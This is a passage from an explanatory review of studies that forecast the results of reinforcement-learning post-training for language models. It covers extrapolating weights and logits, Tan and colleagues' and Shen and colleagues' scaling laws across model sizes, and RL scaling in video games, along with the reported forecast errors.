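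Some researchers extrapolate the model instead of its score. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) projects the weights forward from the first 15% to 20% of a run and closely matches the accuracy of full training on a mathematics benchmark. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with the model's output logits. Its extrapolated model averaged 46.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for real training. The method is a useful shortcut, but as a forecast of the real run, its result was 1.9 percentage points too high.

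Two studies have made predictions across model sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They modelled the error rate L as

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

Here k is the rate of learning at model size N, and K_max is its upper limit. With constants fitted to base models of up to 32 billion parameters, ten times the compute removes about 10% of the errors at 7 billion parameters, 25% at 72 billion, and at most 30% at any size. The predicted rate for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched its actual rate in training. But the law has no formula for E(N), which sets the height of the curve, so it predicts how fast a larger model will improve but not what it will score. A more detailed version in the paper's appendix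 needed two constants from the 72-billion-parameter run itself.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, went further, though only with small models that solve chess puzzles. They combined a Chinchilla-style law for pretraining loss with a rule for reinforcement learning:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

The function f converts the pretraining loss L_pt into a pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. The function g gives the improvement for each tenfold increase in compute, and depends on model size N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T. The team fitted the law to 36 runs across four model sizes, then left out each size in turn and predicted its results from the other three. The typical error in pass rate was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes and 0.048 for the largest, with 680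 million parameters. Only the prediction for the largest size required extrapolating to a larger model, so its error is the best guide to how the method would perform in practice.

Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster and reached higher pass rates. But all the checkpoints came from one model with a billion parameters, so the experiment tests the effect of longer pretraining, not size.

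Reinforcement learning outside language models may be easier to predict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts of performance, hyperparameters and the best division of compute in two video-game environments, for runs with up to a hundred times more compute. Elo scores, which rate players by their results against each other, were much more predictable than the average game score. Neither study of language models across sizes reports a forecast registered before the larger run, as Marin's were for pretraining. Neither tests the mixture of programming, tool use and other tasks on which companies now train their largest models.
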